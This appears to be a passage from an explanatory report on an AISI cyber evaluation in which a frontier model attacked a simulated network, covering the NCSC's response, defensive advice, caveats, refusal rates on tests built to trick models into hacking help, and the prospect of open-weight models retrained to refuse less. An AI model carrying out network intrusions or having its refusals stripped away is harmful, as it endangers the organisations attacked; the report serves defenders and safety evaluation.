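The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. Help Net Security and Diario TI report that he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own.

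Part of his reasoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

Haigh also thinks that defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time. Since GPT-6.2 Astra needed at least five hours on Zero Energy, a team that investigates alerts within an hour would usually have a chance to intervene, while a company that leaves a Friday evening alert until Monday would not. He therefore advises organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours, monitor those systems continuously, and be able to isolate a compromised machine while keeping essential services running. He also recommends treating any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

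### The case for caution

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh himself cautions that the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would also have to get past the developer's safeguards, gain initial access to the network, and then avoid or outrun the defenders. The models on Zero Energy faced none of these obstacles in full.

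OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards have improved substantially by the company's own measure, but an attacker can try many approaches and keep using one that works. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

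Such safeguards protect organisations only while the most capable models remain under their developers' control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to refuse fewer requests. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the capability seen on Zero Energy.

That forecast is consistent with the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured for earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so the same gap would put a comparable open-weight model between March and June 2027. However, AISI cautions that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability. Kimi K3 failed to complete any browser exploits, which suggests that open-weight models could take longer.
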